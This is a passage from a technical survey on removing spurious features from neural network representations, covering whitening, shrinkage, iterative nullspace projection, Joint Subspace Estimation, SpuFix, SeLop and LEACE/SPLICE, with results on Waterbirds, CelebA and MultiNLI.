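Whitening divides by estimated standard deviations, which are unreliable when there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions. Suppose the true variance is one in every direction and there are twice as many examples as dimensions. The eigenvalues of the measured covariance matrix will then range from about 0.09 to 2.9, by a standard result in random matrix theory. Whitening would stretch the direction with the lowest measured variance more than threefold, although its true variance is the same as that of every other direction. As the number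 of examples falls towards the number of dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero and the stretching grows without limit.

In the artificial data, the damage is greatest when the numbers of noise coordinates and examples are nearly equal. The limit formula for the noise weights implies that with $\sigma = 0.1$ and twice as many noise coordinates as examples, noise moves the output on a new example by about 0.1. With 1% more noise coordinates than examples, noise moves the output by about 1, as much as the core feature does. The damage is smaller with far fewer noise coordinates because the classifier can't fit the labels using noise, and with far more because it spreads the fit over many small weights.

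Holstege and colleagues therefore use a corrected covariance matrix from Ledoit and Wolf (2020), in *Analytical Nonlinear Shrinkage of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*. This estimator keeps the measured eigenvectors and corrects each eigenvalue. The ideal replacement is the true variance along the measured eigenvector, which would be exactly one in the example above. Nobody can compute it directly without knowing the true covariance matrix, but Ledoit and Wolf estimate it from the spread of the measured eigenvalues. When there are more examples than dimensions, the replacement for an eigenvalue $\lambda$ is

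$$d(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{[\pi c \lambda f(\lambda)]^2 + [1 - c - \pi c \lambda H_f(\lambda)]^2}.$$

Here $c$ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, $f$ is the density of the measured eigenvalues, and $H_f$ is the Hilbert transform of $f$. The transform is positive where many eigenvalues lie just above $\lambda$ and negative where they lie just below, so it pulls each eigenvalue towards its neighbours. If $c$ is close to zero, the denominator is close to one and the eigenvalues hardly change.

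The correction improved average results on the Waterbirds and CelebA benchmarks by less than the theory might suggest, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

### Results on the benchmarks

Holstege and colleagues finetuned an image network on Waterbirds and CelebA and a language model on MultiNLI. They then fitted an $\ell_2$-penalised logistic regression to the training representations and chose the penalty by validation accuracy averaged over the classes. They did not use group labels at any step.

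On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points compared with no preprocessing and by 23.6 points compared with standardising. It also gave a significant improvement on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. The unweighted average over groups rose on both image datasets too, so the worst group's gain outweighed any losses in the other groups. Newer networks gave similar results, except that standardising did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

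To check the explanation, the researchers computed the variance of each classifier's output divided by its squared weight norm, $w^\top \Sigma w / w^\top w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. A high ratio means the weights lie along high-variance directions. The ratio was high for the ordinary probes and much lower for the whitened ones. Standardising fits the explanation less well. It also lowered the ratio, though by less than whitening, but it reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about ten points compared with no preprocessing.

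On MultiNLI, whitening moved the classifier towards low-variance directions but did not change its worst-group accuracy much. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that a classifier may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

They also added whitening to DFR, to AFR and to NeuronTune, which deletes coordinates that tend to be large when the network makes mistakes. On Waterbirds, whitening improved DFR and AFR, but it improved NeuronTune only relative to standardising. Most differences on the other datasets were not significant, and NeuronTune lost 0.8 points on MultiNLI. The existing methods had usually already moved the classifier away from high-variance directions, so whitening had less to correct.

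The DFR result comes from a harder setting than the original. Holstege and colleagues used a Waterbirds validation set as skewed as the training set, with 13 waterbirds on land instead of 133, so each balanced subset had only 52 images. They also replaced DFR's $\ell_1$ penalty with an $\ell_2$ penalty, which is the kind their argument applies to. Whether whitening would help the original version of DFR remains untested.

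### When the core feature has more variance

Whitening needs no information about the spurious feature, but it assumes that this feature has more variance than the core one. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, give some support for this assumption. They trained small networks to output two independent properties of a string of bits. The easy one was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in the layer before the output. The hard property was almost invisible in a plot of the two directions with the most variance.

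Image networks did not always follow this pattern. When the task was to report an object's colour, texture and shape, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which add connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, even though they learned it last. A probe on the ResNet representation would favour shape by default, and whitening would remove that advantage. The ResNets' preference for shape reversed in images with three objects and simpler labels.

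*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* whitened only the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs, to varying degrees. The more it equalised the backgrounds' variances, the less a regression relied on them, but the loss on ordinary test images rose because backgrounds are useful for prediction there. Whitening only the background requires knowing which pixels belong to it, but does not change the core feature's variance.

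The optimiser Muon provides a similar test because it gives every direction of a weight update roughly the same size, as whitening does for data. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) treats colour as the dominant feature in coloured digits, and reports that Muon learned digit shape faster than stochastic gradient descent and had better worst-group accuracy. Muon also did better on a language task in which negation words were the spurious feature. But it did not always do better in the experiment with digits and a spurious pixel from *To Use or not to Use Muon*. At the pixel's default brightness, the network trained by gradient descent ended up relying more on the digit, while the one trained by Muon relied more on the pixel.

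The same paper gives an example where equal treatment prevents a network from finding shared structure. A linear network had to translate four numbers between seven input formats and seven output channels, but was trained on only some of the pairings. Gradient descent found a common solution that also worked for the other pairings. A simplified version of Muon fitted the training pairings perfectly but failed on the rest.

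### Loss of useful information

Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) found in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* that whitening can reduce accuracy even without a spurious feature. They consider networks whose first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction. After training by gradient descent, such a network's predictions can depend on the inputs only through the inner products between examples. Whitening removes information from these inner products. If the data have at least as many dimensions as examples, whitening the training and test data together makes all examples perpendicular and equally long. The network then has no basis for generalising from the inputs, so its test accuracy is at chance.

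Whitening based on the training data alone does less damage, because a new example can still resemble some training examples more than others. Fully connected networks trained on whitened CIFAR-10 images still did about 20 points worse at the largest dataset size, where there were roughly ten examples per dimension.

A linear model shows why. When gradient descent minimises squared error, starting from zero, the weight along eigenvector $k$ after time $t$ is

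$$w_k(t) = \left(1 - e^{-\lambda_k t}\right) w_k^*,$$

where $w_k^*$ is its final value. The model learns high-variance directions first. If those carry the signal and the others mostly carry noise, stopping early keeps the signal and leaves out much of the noise. Whitening sets every $\lambda_k$ to one, so the model learns both at the same rate. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020) finds a matching split for linear regression. An optimiser that rescales directions in a similar way has less systematic error when the signal is concentrated in low-variance directions, while plain gradient descent has less when the signal is spread evenly.

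Wadia and colleagues measured accuracy on data similar to the training data, so their results do not contradict the gains in worst-group accuracy. Holstege and colleagues argue that whitening destroys the information that leads a probe to simple features, and that losing this information can help when conditions change.

Wadia and colleagues also suggest that regularising the transformation may remove most of the harm. In their tests of a related optimiser, partial rescaling gave a lower test loss than either full rescaling or none. Ledoit and Wolf's correction similarly limits how far whitening stretches poorly measured directions, which may be why whitening helped DFR on Waterbirds even though 52 images in 2,048 dimensions should have been close to the worst case.

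## Estimating the spurious subspace in a representation

Reweighting and whitening leave the spurious feature in the representation. To remove it, one has to know where it is. Most removal methods assume that it occupies a linear subspace, so that a few directions carry everything the representation encodes about it. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span this subspace, then

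$$h' = (I - VV^\top)\,h$$

is the representation with the feature projected out. With a single column, this is the projection formula from the two-dimensional drawing of birds and backgrounds.

The assumption is an idealisation. For example, Le and colleagues found neurons that switch between responding to skin lesions and responding to patches, and a fixed direction can't separate these responses. The assumption is easiest to defend just before the last layer. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) note in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* that the last layer of a two-class network can't use non-linear information about the spurious feature. Earlier layers can pass on such information, so removing a linear subspace there guarantees less.

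### Why a probe for the background leans towards the bird

The usual way to estimate a spurious direction is to fit a probe for the spurious feature and use the probe's weight vector. When the spurious and core features are correlated, the core feature helps predict the spurious one, so the weight vector also includes core directions.

This error can be large, as the Waterbirds counts show in the square with one group at each corner. A simple estimate of the background direction is the average of all images on water minus the average of all images on land. The two averages differ by 2 along the background axis, as they should. But most images on water show waterbirds and nearly all images on land show landbirds, so the average bird coordinate is 0.70 on water and −0.97 on land. The estimated direction is therefore $(1.67, 2)$, which is 40 degrees from the background axis.

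Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a max-margin probe for the background can use the bird even when the background coordinate alone predicts the background perfectly. The ideal probe uses only the background and is already 100% accurate. But if the bird also predicts the background correctly for the examples nearest that probe's boundary, giving the bird a little weight moves the boundary away from all of them, which increases the margin.

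Suppose the majority groups are at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and the minority groups have more pronounced birds, with landbirds on water at $(-3, 1)$ and waterbirds on land at $(3, -1)$. The ideal probe has a margin of 1. A probe along $(0.71, 0.71)$ has a margin of 1.41 for all four groups, the largest of any direction, so the max-margin probe weights the bird and the background equally. In the original square, where all four groups are equally close to the boundary, tilting the boundary would bring the minority groups closer, so it would stay vertical.

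### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, to remove protected attributes such as gender from representations.

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation.
2. Project the classifier's weight vector out of every representation.
3. Fit a new classifier to the result, and repeat until the attribute is no longer predictable.

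One projection is rarely enough to remove the attribute, because several directions usually carry information about it. For an attribute with two values, each projection removes one dimension.

If INLP starts with the leaning probe from the example, projecting out $(0.71, 0.71)$ sends both majority groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, to $(0, 0)$, so no classifier can tell them apart. Waterbirds on land move to $(2, -2)$ and landbirds on water to $(-2, 2)$. The only remaining direction is the bird coordinate minus the background coordinate, so a water background counts as evidence against a waterbird.

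Kumar and colleagues call this mixing, and prove that later projections can't undo it. The background is still partly predictable, so INLP continues, and in this example the second projection removes everything. In higher dimensions, the representation shrinks each time INLP removes another direction, and can reach zero after enough rounds.

Their experiments on synthetic data and three text tasks fit the theory. As the correlation grew stronger, INLP removed more of the core features, until the classifier was guessing at random. When they started from a classifier that did not use the spurious feature at all, INLP made it either use the feature or lose accuracy. This undermines amnesic probing, a common test of whether a network uses a feature. Researchers remove the feature with INLP and see whether accuracy drops, but it can drop even if the network never used the feature.

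Adversarial removal has a similar weakness. It trains the representation so that a second classifier can't predict the spurious feature. Several representations may reduce that classifier to chance accuracy, and training then tends toward the one with the largest margin on the main task, which may still contain the spurious feature.

Using fewer projections limits the damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection based on class means removed gender information from word representations about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. But a single projection still needs the right direction, and the 40-degree error above came from estimating the direction with class means.

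### Joint Subspace Estimation

Joint Subspace Estimation (JSE), the method of Holstege and colleagues, estimates the spurious and core subspaces together and requires them to be perpendicular. It needs both labels for its training examples. The basic step fits two logistic regressions at once:

$$\min_{w_s, w_c, b_s, b_c} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(w_s \cdot h_i + b_s,\, s_i) + \ell(w_c \cdot h_i + b_c,\, y_i)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_s \cdot w_c = 0,$$

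where $s_i$ is the spurious label, such as the background, $y_i$ is the core label, and $\ell$ is the logistic loss. To enforce the constraint, the algorithm computes the core predictions using only the part of $w_c$ that is perpendicular to $w_s$.

The drawing shows why this helps. Fitted separately, each weight vector would lean towards the other's axis. But perpendicular vectors have to turn together, so if $w_s$ leans towards the bird axis, say along $(0.3, 1)$, then $w_c$ must point along $(1, -0.3)$. This gives the background a negative weight in $w_c$, which makes the predictions from $w_c$ worse. The pulls on the two vectors therefore oppose each other, and they cancel out if both features are equally easy to predict.

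In higher dimensions the vectors are less constrained, so the first spurious vector may still have components along core directions. JSE uses two nested loops to address this.

1. Start with the original representation and project out any spurious directions accepted so far.
2. Fit the two regressions. If the core vector passes the tests below, project it out as well and fit again. Continue until a core vector fails.
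3. Take the spurious vector from the last fit, which is perpendicular to all the core directions found in this round. If it passes its own tests, add it to the spurious subspace, put the core directions back and return to step 1. If it fails, stop.

Finally, JSE projects out the spurious subspace and fits a new last layer. Swapping the two loops made little difference on Waterbirds.

A spurious direction $v$ must pass two tests. Logistic regression on the single number $v \cdot h$ must predict the spurious label better than always guessing the more common value, and it must predict the spurious label better than it predicts the core label. INLP applies only the first test, so it can remove a direction that mainly carries the core feature. The tests for core directions swap the two labels.

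Both tests compare two losses on each validation example. Let $\bar d_g$ be the average difference in group $g$, $s_g^2$ its variance and $n_g$ the number of examples. With four groups, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\frac{1}{4}\sum_g \bar d_g - \Delta}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{16}\sum_g s_g^2 / n_g}}.$$

A spurious direction passes if $t$ is below −1.645, the critical value at the 5% significance level, in both tests. Every group has equal weight because, in a plain average over skewed data, a direction that encodes only the background would seem to predict the bird almost as well as it predicts the background. With equal weights, it predicts the bird correctly only half the time.

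The constant $\Delta$ is zero by default and matters only in the second test. If backgrounds are much easier to predict than birds, even a direction that mostly carries the bird may predict the background better than the bird. Holstege and colleagues suggest setting $\Delta$ to the difference between the losses of the first pair of vectors, each measured on its own label. In a simulation with an easier spurious label, this adjustment prevented a drop in accuracy at a correlation of 0.9.

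### How well JSE works

The table gives worst-group accuracies on test data without a spurious correlation. In the toy data, two of the 20 coordinates carry the features, and their correlation is 0.9. In the other training sets, the two labels match in 90% of examples. The MultiNLI task here is to detect contradictions, and the spurious feature is "!!" at the end of the second sentence. RLACE trains a projection against a classifier trained to predict the spurious feature, and LEACE computes a projection that provably stops all linear classifiers from predicting it.

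| Method | Toy data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.4% | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 47.1% | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| RLACE | 52.3% | 57.4% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LEACE | 51.0% | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 80.3% | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

On Waterbirds, the older methods failed in the way the two-dimensional example predicts. After LEACE, accuracy was 91.1% for landbirds on water but only 61.1% for landbirds on land, the largest training group. After INLP, heat maps showed a classifier using a water background as evidence for a landbird. When the bird and background labels matched only half the time in training, all the methods reached about 87.5%, so the correlation caused the damage.

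More data makes this failure worse. On the toy data, INLP's accuracy fell as the sample grew, because a probe trained on more examples is more likely to detect that the core feature helps predict the spurious one. JSE, by contrast, had trouble telling the two features apart when there were few examples and the correlation was strong.

JSE did less well on MultiNLI, where the representations come from the language model BERT. It was about level with LEACE when the labels matched in 80% of examples and four points behind at 90%. Holstege and colleagues suspect that finetuning made the two features overlap in BERT's representation. A second experiment fits this explanation. They finetuned BERT only on sentence pairs without "!!", so the punctuation could not help it predict the label during finetuning, and then applied each removal method. JSE did not reduce accuracy, while the other methods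 reduced it more as the correlation grew.

Accuracy alone is not a strong reason to choose JSE over reweighting, which can use the same labels. The simplest comparison is a new last layer trained on batches with balanced labels. On Waterbirds, this scored 87.6%, almost the same as JSE, when the labels matched in 90% of examples. When they matched in 95%, as in the standard dataset, it scored 86.4% and JSE scored 83.3%. It also beat JSE on CelebA (77.9%) and MultiNLI (68.8%) when the labels matched in 90% of examples.

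JSE may have an advantage when spurious labels are scarce, because it can estimate the subspace from a few labelled images and then train the last layer on all the data. On CelebA, its average worst-group accuracy was higher than that of balanced sampling with 500 labelled images, but lower with 1,000 or 1,500.

### Whether the two subspaces are perpendicular

Two features can be correlated in the data and still lie along perpendicular directions, as they do in the square, but training does not guarantee that the directions will be perpendicular. Suppose they are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the encoder doubles its first coordinate. They become $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, which meet at 53 degrees. If the last layer halves its weight on that coordinate, every prediction stays the same. The angle between two features therefore depends partly on the scale of the coordinates, which the predictions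 do not determine.

Holstege and colleagues offer a weaker reading of the assumption, in which the true subspaces may not be perpendicular but, in a high-dimensional space, may have perpendicular parts that predict the labels nearly as well. They also tested JSE on toy data with an angle of 75 degrees between the core and spurious directions. JSE removed a little of the core direction and left a little of the spurious one, and its accuracy was slightly lower than with perpendicular directions. The other methods still did worse, losing part of the core direction even when the features were uncorrelated, because a projection removes whatever overlaps with the spurious direction.

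That test used a modest tilt and only one direction per feature. The MultiNLI results suggest that overlap can be a bigger problem in a finetuned language model.

### Inspecting principal components

Labelling the spurious feature in every image is impractical for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and many possible spurious features. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SpuFix, in which people instead inspect a few directions per class.

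For class $k$, the method multiplies each coordinate of the representation by its last-layer weight for that class. The resulting vector $\psi_k(x)$ has entries that add up to the class score, apart from a constant. A principal component analysis of these vectors over the class's training images gives perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and the score becomes

$$f_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x), \qquad \alpha_l(x) = (\mathbf{1} \cdot v_l)\,\left(v_l \cdot (\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k)\right),$$

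where $\bar\psi_k$ is the class average and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Each $\alpha_l$ is the contribution of one component to the score.

For each of the 128 components with the most variance, the researchers start from a grey image and change it to maximize $\alpha_l$. They keep the ten components whose generated images the network assigns to the class most confidently. A person then looks at the generated image, the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$, and heat maps of what the component responds to. If all of these mainly show something other than the class object, the component is spurious. The network must be trained to resist adversarial changes, because otherwise the generated images look like noise.

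One component for hummingbirds represented a bird feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the training images. Several networks classified pictures of a feeder without a hummingbird as hummingbirds, even when there were bees on it. Inspecting all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours, and after a second person checked the results, there were 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

SpuFix then subtracts the positive contributions of these components from the class score:

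$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x), 0\},$$

where $S_k$ is the set of spurious components for class $k$. This is narrower than a projection. A feeder can no longer raise the score for "hummingbird", but its absence can still lower it, and the scores for other classes stay the same. To transfer the fix to another network, the method looks for the direction in that network's weighted representation that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the training images.

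Neuhaus and colleagues tested this on images that show a spurious feature without the class object. They measured AUC, here the probability that the network assigns a higher class probability to a real image of the class than to one of these images. For the network used in the inspection, AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the lost accuracy was on test images in which cropping had removed the object, so the network had been right only because of the spurious feature. Other networks gained less, with one of the largest gains being from 0.882 to 0.907 with no loss of accuracy.

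Part of the first network's gain comes from how the test images were chosen, because the researchers searched for them by ranking photographs by $\alpha_l$, the quantity that SpuFix cuts off. The method can also miss features that hardly vary within a class. If every hummingbird photograph showed a feeder, the feeder would be part of the class average and might not appear in any component.

### Learning the subspace from the task loss

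Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection*, estimate the spurious subspace without labels for spurious features or human inspection. Their method, SeLop, detects manipulated faces using CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. They found that 32 principal components accounted for over 75% of the variance in CLIP's features for image patches, and argue that these components mostly encode identity, background and other information unrelated to forgery.

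SeLop places a trainable matrix in each of CLIP's last 12 layers. A QR decomposition turns the matrix into 32 perpendicular columns of length one, $Q$. The layer then replaces the patch features $X$, with one patch per row, by

$$X' = X\,(I - QQ^\top).$$

CLIP's own weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only these matrices and the final classifier, about 390,000 parameters in all, to minimise the ordinary classification loss.

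Wang and colleagues argue that this is enough to find the spurious subspace. They reason that if $Q$ captures a shortcut, removing it improves generalisation, and if $Q$ captures real signs of forgery, the loss rises and pushes $Q$ away from them. But a shortcut also lowers the training loss, so removing it raises the loss and pushes $Q$ away from it too, and the training loss does not measure any gain in generalisation to new datasets.

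The problem is clear for a linear classifier on a frozen representation. Let $w$ be the weights that ordinary training would choose. If all the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular to $w$, the projection doesn't change any score. It therefore leaves the lowest possible training loss unchanged, and the classifier can keep using every shortcut. In SeLop, the projected features pass through further layers, so the projection can change what the network computes, but the loss still falls only if the change helps on the training data.

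The method generalises well. After training on one collection of videos, it reached an AUC of 0.901 on the Celeb-DF-v2 dataset and 0.853 on DFDC, compared with 0.763 and 0.742 for unmodified CLIP. Its average over five datasets was 0.902, compared with 0.896 for the best earlier detector with results on all five. However, the 32 directions and 12 layers were chosen from a comparison that included some of the same test datasets. With 36 directions in 16 layers, AUC on DFDC was 0.713, below that of unmodified CLIP.

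To check what SeLop removes, Wang and colleagues kept only the removed part, $XQQ^\top$, and retrained the classifier. AUC fell to 0.544 on Celeb-DF-v2 and 0.661 on DFDC. They take this as evidence that the removed subspace is spurious, but a subspace that doesn't help predict the label on any dataset would also score close to chance. AUC may also have fallen because reducing the features to 32 dimensions disrupts the frozen layers. A shortcut should predict the label well on the training dataset and badly elsewhere, so the informative test would be to measure the classifier's accuracy on data like the training data, using only the removed part.

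SeLop may be removing variation that is irrelevant to the label. The fake videos in its training set are altered versions of the real ones, so the background may be a poor predictor of the label. Removing such variation could lower the training loss and also help on new data. That would explain the results, but it would not imply that the method works on a dataset like Waterbirds, where the background does predict the label.

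### Recovering the subspace from several environments

Data from several environments can supply the missing information, because the link between a spurious feature and the label may change from one environment to another. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analyse when this is enough to recover the subspaces. In their model, the $d$-dimensional input is the sum of a core part in a $k$-dimensional subspace and a spurious part in the perpendicular subspace. The core part predicts the label $Y$ in the same way in every environment. In the case they study most closely, the spurious part in environment $e$ is

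$$X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)}\, Y + \text{noise},$$

where the vector $\mu^{(e)}$ gives the strength with which each spurious direction follows the label.

If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every environment, we cannot identify the core subspace however much data we have, because the spurious features look as stable as the core ones. Varying only one spurious feature is not enough either. For example, if the link between background and label differs between two collections of bird photographs but the link between lighting and label does not, comparing the collections can reveal that the background is spurious, but not that the lighting is.

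Zhou and colleagues prove that the core subspace is identifiable, apart from exceptional cases, if the differences $\mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')}$ span the whole spurious subspace. The differences between $m$ environments span at most $m - 1$ dimensions, so spanning the subspace takes at least $d - k + 1$ environments, or 2,039 for a representation with 2,048 dimensions, 10 of them core. The condition is not necessary, and fewer environments can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

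The amount of data also depends on how much the environments differ. Let $\gamma$ measure the largest difference between environments in any spurious coordinate. If every spurious direction varies on at least this scale, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{m\,\gamma^2}.$$

Halving the differences between environments quadruples the amount of data required. No method can guarantee a small error with fewer than half the critical number of examples.

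Even with enough data, finding the subspace may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases with a single core direction and as few as two environments, in which an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate number of examples. Any fast algorithm that succeeded in these cases could also be used to find a hidden sparse direction, a problem they assume is hard. They base this assumption on related hardness results but do not derive it from them.

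The construction shows less about removing spurious features than the paper's title suggests. It starts with data containing the hidden predictive direction and adds one coordinate whose link to the label varies between environments. That coordinate is easy to find, and once it is deleted, the relation between the remaining inputs and the label is the same in every environment. The hard part is finding the predictive direction among many useless ones, which would be just as hard without a spurious feature.

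The simulations used four environments and 20 coordinates, four of them core. Increasing $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of core coordinates correctly identified from 20%, the level expected by chance, to 100%. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

For real data, Zhou and colleagues suggest a rough check before collecting more examples. They compute the correlation between each coordinate of the representation and the label in every environment, take the range across environments, and then take the median of these ranges over all coordinates. On Waterbirds, this median rose from 0.22 in their low-diversity setting to 0.42 in their high-diversity one. The worst-group accuracy of invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features with a stable link to the label, rose from 74% to 86%. But the overall correlation between bird and background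 was also much weaker in the high-diversity setting. This could account for much of the gain, since ERM, which ignores environments, improved even more, from 68% to 84%.

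## Projecting a concept out and what goes with it

INLP and JSE differ in how they choose the directions to delete. With any choice, two questions remain: how much a projection must delete before no linear classifier can find the concept, and what happens to the rest of the representation. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact answer to the first question.

### Linear guardedness

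Let $h$ be the representation and $z$ the concept to remove, such as the background of a bird photograph. The representation linearly guards $z$ if no linear classifier can predict $z$ from $h$ with a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including squared error and logistic loss.

Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can predict $z$ from $h$ better than a constant guess if and only if the average of $h$ is the same for every value of $z$. With a convex loss, replacing each example's score from a linear classifier with the average score of all examples that share its value of $z$ can't raise the average loss. If the averages of $h$ are equal, these average scores are equal too, because the scores are linear in $h$. The replacement is then a constant guess that does at least as well as the classifier. Conversely, if the averages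 of $h$ differ, putting a little weight on the difference between them brings the logistic loss below that of the best constant guess.

Equal averages amount to zero covariance. With $z$ coded as 0 or 1, the covariance between coordinate $i$ and the concept is

$$\text{Cov}(h_i, z) = P(z=1)\left(\mathbb{E}[h_i \mid z=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_i]\right),$$

which is zero only if the average for $z=1$ matches the overall average. A linear map $P$ changes the covariance vector $c = \text{Cov}(h, z)$ to $Pc$. Linear guardedness therefore requires deleting the direction $c$, and deleting it is enough. A concept with two values costs one dimension.

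INLP usually deletes far more. When Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 part-of-speech tags from the language model BERT, their own method took out 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP took out 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than chance.

### What a projection deletes and where the rest lands

A projection is a linear map that gives the same result whether it is applied once or twice. Its kernel is the set of vectors it sends to zero, and its range is the set of vectors it can produce. Casting shadows on a wall is a projection whose kernel is the direction of the light and whose range is the wall. Tilting the wall moves the shadows, but points that had the same shadow before still do, because the direction of the light hasn't changed.

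The projections in earlier sections were orthogonal, with the range perpendicular to the kernel. Linear guardedness fixes only what the kernel must contain, which leaves the range free. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses this freedom to change the representation as little as possible. For a representation with mean zero, it solves

$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Ph - h \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Cov}(Ph, z) = 0,$$

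and the solution is

$$P_{\text{LEACE}} = I - W^{+} Q\, W.$$

Here $W$ whitens the representation, $Q$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with $z$ after whitening, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from the original vector. This leaves the other directions at roughly their original scale, unlike whitening used alone as a mitigation.

For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to

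$$h' = h - \frac{\hat z(h)}{\text{Var}(\hat z)}\, c,$$

where $\hat z(h)$ is the best linear prediction of $z$ from $h$ by least squares, with its mean subtracted. LEACE moves each example along $c$ until this prediction is zero.

The task label $y$ appears nowhere in this. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint to protect it,

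$$\text{Cov}(Ph, y) = \text{Cov}(h, y).$$

They call the method SPLICE, which the published version of the paper renames SPLINCE. If the covariance matrix of $h$ has full rank, one can write the solution as

$$P_{\text{SPLICE}} = W^{+}\, V\,(U^\top V)^{-1}\, U^\top\, W.$$

$W$ whitens the representation, and $U^\top$ gives the coordinates of the part perpendicular to the concept's directions. The columns of $V$ span the new range, which consists of the directions that covary with the label and everything perpendicular to both the label's and the concept's directions. The factor $(U^\top V)^{-1}$ converts the coordinates from $U^\top$ into coefficients on the columns of $V$, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. Setting $V = U$ gives LEACE, so SPLICE and LEACE have the same kernel and differ only in range. SPLICE has no solution if the label and a two-valued concept covary with the representation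 along the same direction.

### Two correlated features

Suppose a representation has two coordinates,

$$x_1 = y + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = z + \text{noise},$$

where the bird $y$ and the background $z$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. Their correlation is 0.8, so they agree in 90% of examples, and the noise in each coordinate is independent with standard deviation 0.3.

The covariance of the representation with the background is $(0.8, 1)$, which leans towards the bird for the same reason as a probe would. Deleting this direction leaves a single number,

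$$r = x_1 - 0.8\,x_2 = y - 0.8z + \text{noise},$$

in which the noise has a standard deviation of 0.38. In majority examples $y = z$, so $r$ is $0.2y$ plus noise, and its sign gives the right bird only 70% of the time. In minority examples $z = -y$, so $r$ is $1.8y$ plus noise and the sign is almost always right. The projection has removed most of the evidence about the bird in 90% of the data.

The alternative is to delete $x_2$ and keep $x_1$. This identifies the bird correctly in more than 99.9% of examples from both groups. But the background is then easy to guess, because it matches the bird 90% of the time.

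SPLICE can't avoid the loss either. The table compares three projections that delete $(0.8, 1)$. The last column gives the score from a frozen last layer with weights $(1, 2)$, the biased classifier from the two-dimensional drawing at the start.

| Projection | Where it puts the remainder | Mean squared change | Covariance with $y$ | Score with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | (1, 0.8) | $x_1 + 2x_2$ |
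| Orthogonal | $(0.61, -0.49)\,r$ | 1.87 | (0.22, −0.18) | $-0.37\,r$ |
| LEACE | $(0.89, -0.14)\,r$ | 1.77 | (0.32, −0.05) | $0.60\,r$ |
| SPLICE | $(2.78, 2.22)\,r$ | 6.42 | (1, 0.8) | $7.22\,r$ |

SPLICE restores the original covariance with the bird by stretching $r$, which stretches the noise by the same factor. So a classifier that uses only $r$ still gets about 70% of majority examples right, however long $r$ is.

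The range can still matter when the last layer is frozen. After the orthogonal projection, the layer's score has the wrong sign, so it misclassifies 70% of majority examples and nearly all minority ones. With LEACE or SPLICE, the same weights correctly classify 70% of majority examples and nearly all minority ones.

### Equal kernels give equal predictions after refitting

Holstege and colleagues prove that the choice of range makes no difference if one refits the last layer without a penalty. Let $P$ and $P'$ be two projections with the same kernel. For any $h$, the difference $h - P'h$ lies in that kernel, so $P$ sends it to zero and $Ph = PP'h$. The score that weights $w$ give to $Ph$ is then

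$$w \cdot Ph = (P^\top w) \cdot P'h,$$

which is also the score that weights $P^\top w$ give to $P'h$. Every classifier available after one projection is therefore available after the other, and minimising the loss leads to the same predictions. In the example, any refitted last layer recovers the sign of $r$.

A penalty on large weights breaks the equivalence, because equivalent classifiers can have weights of different sizes. SPLICE lets a classifier use the label's directions with smaller weights, just as an ordinary probe can use high-variance directions with smaller weights. The theorem also requires the loss to have a minimum. The unpenalised logistic loss has no minimum if a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, as often happens when there are more dimensions than examples. Gradient descent then moves towards the max-margin classifier, which depends on the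 range.

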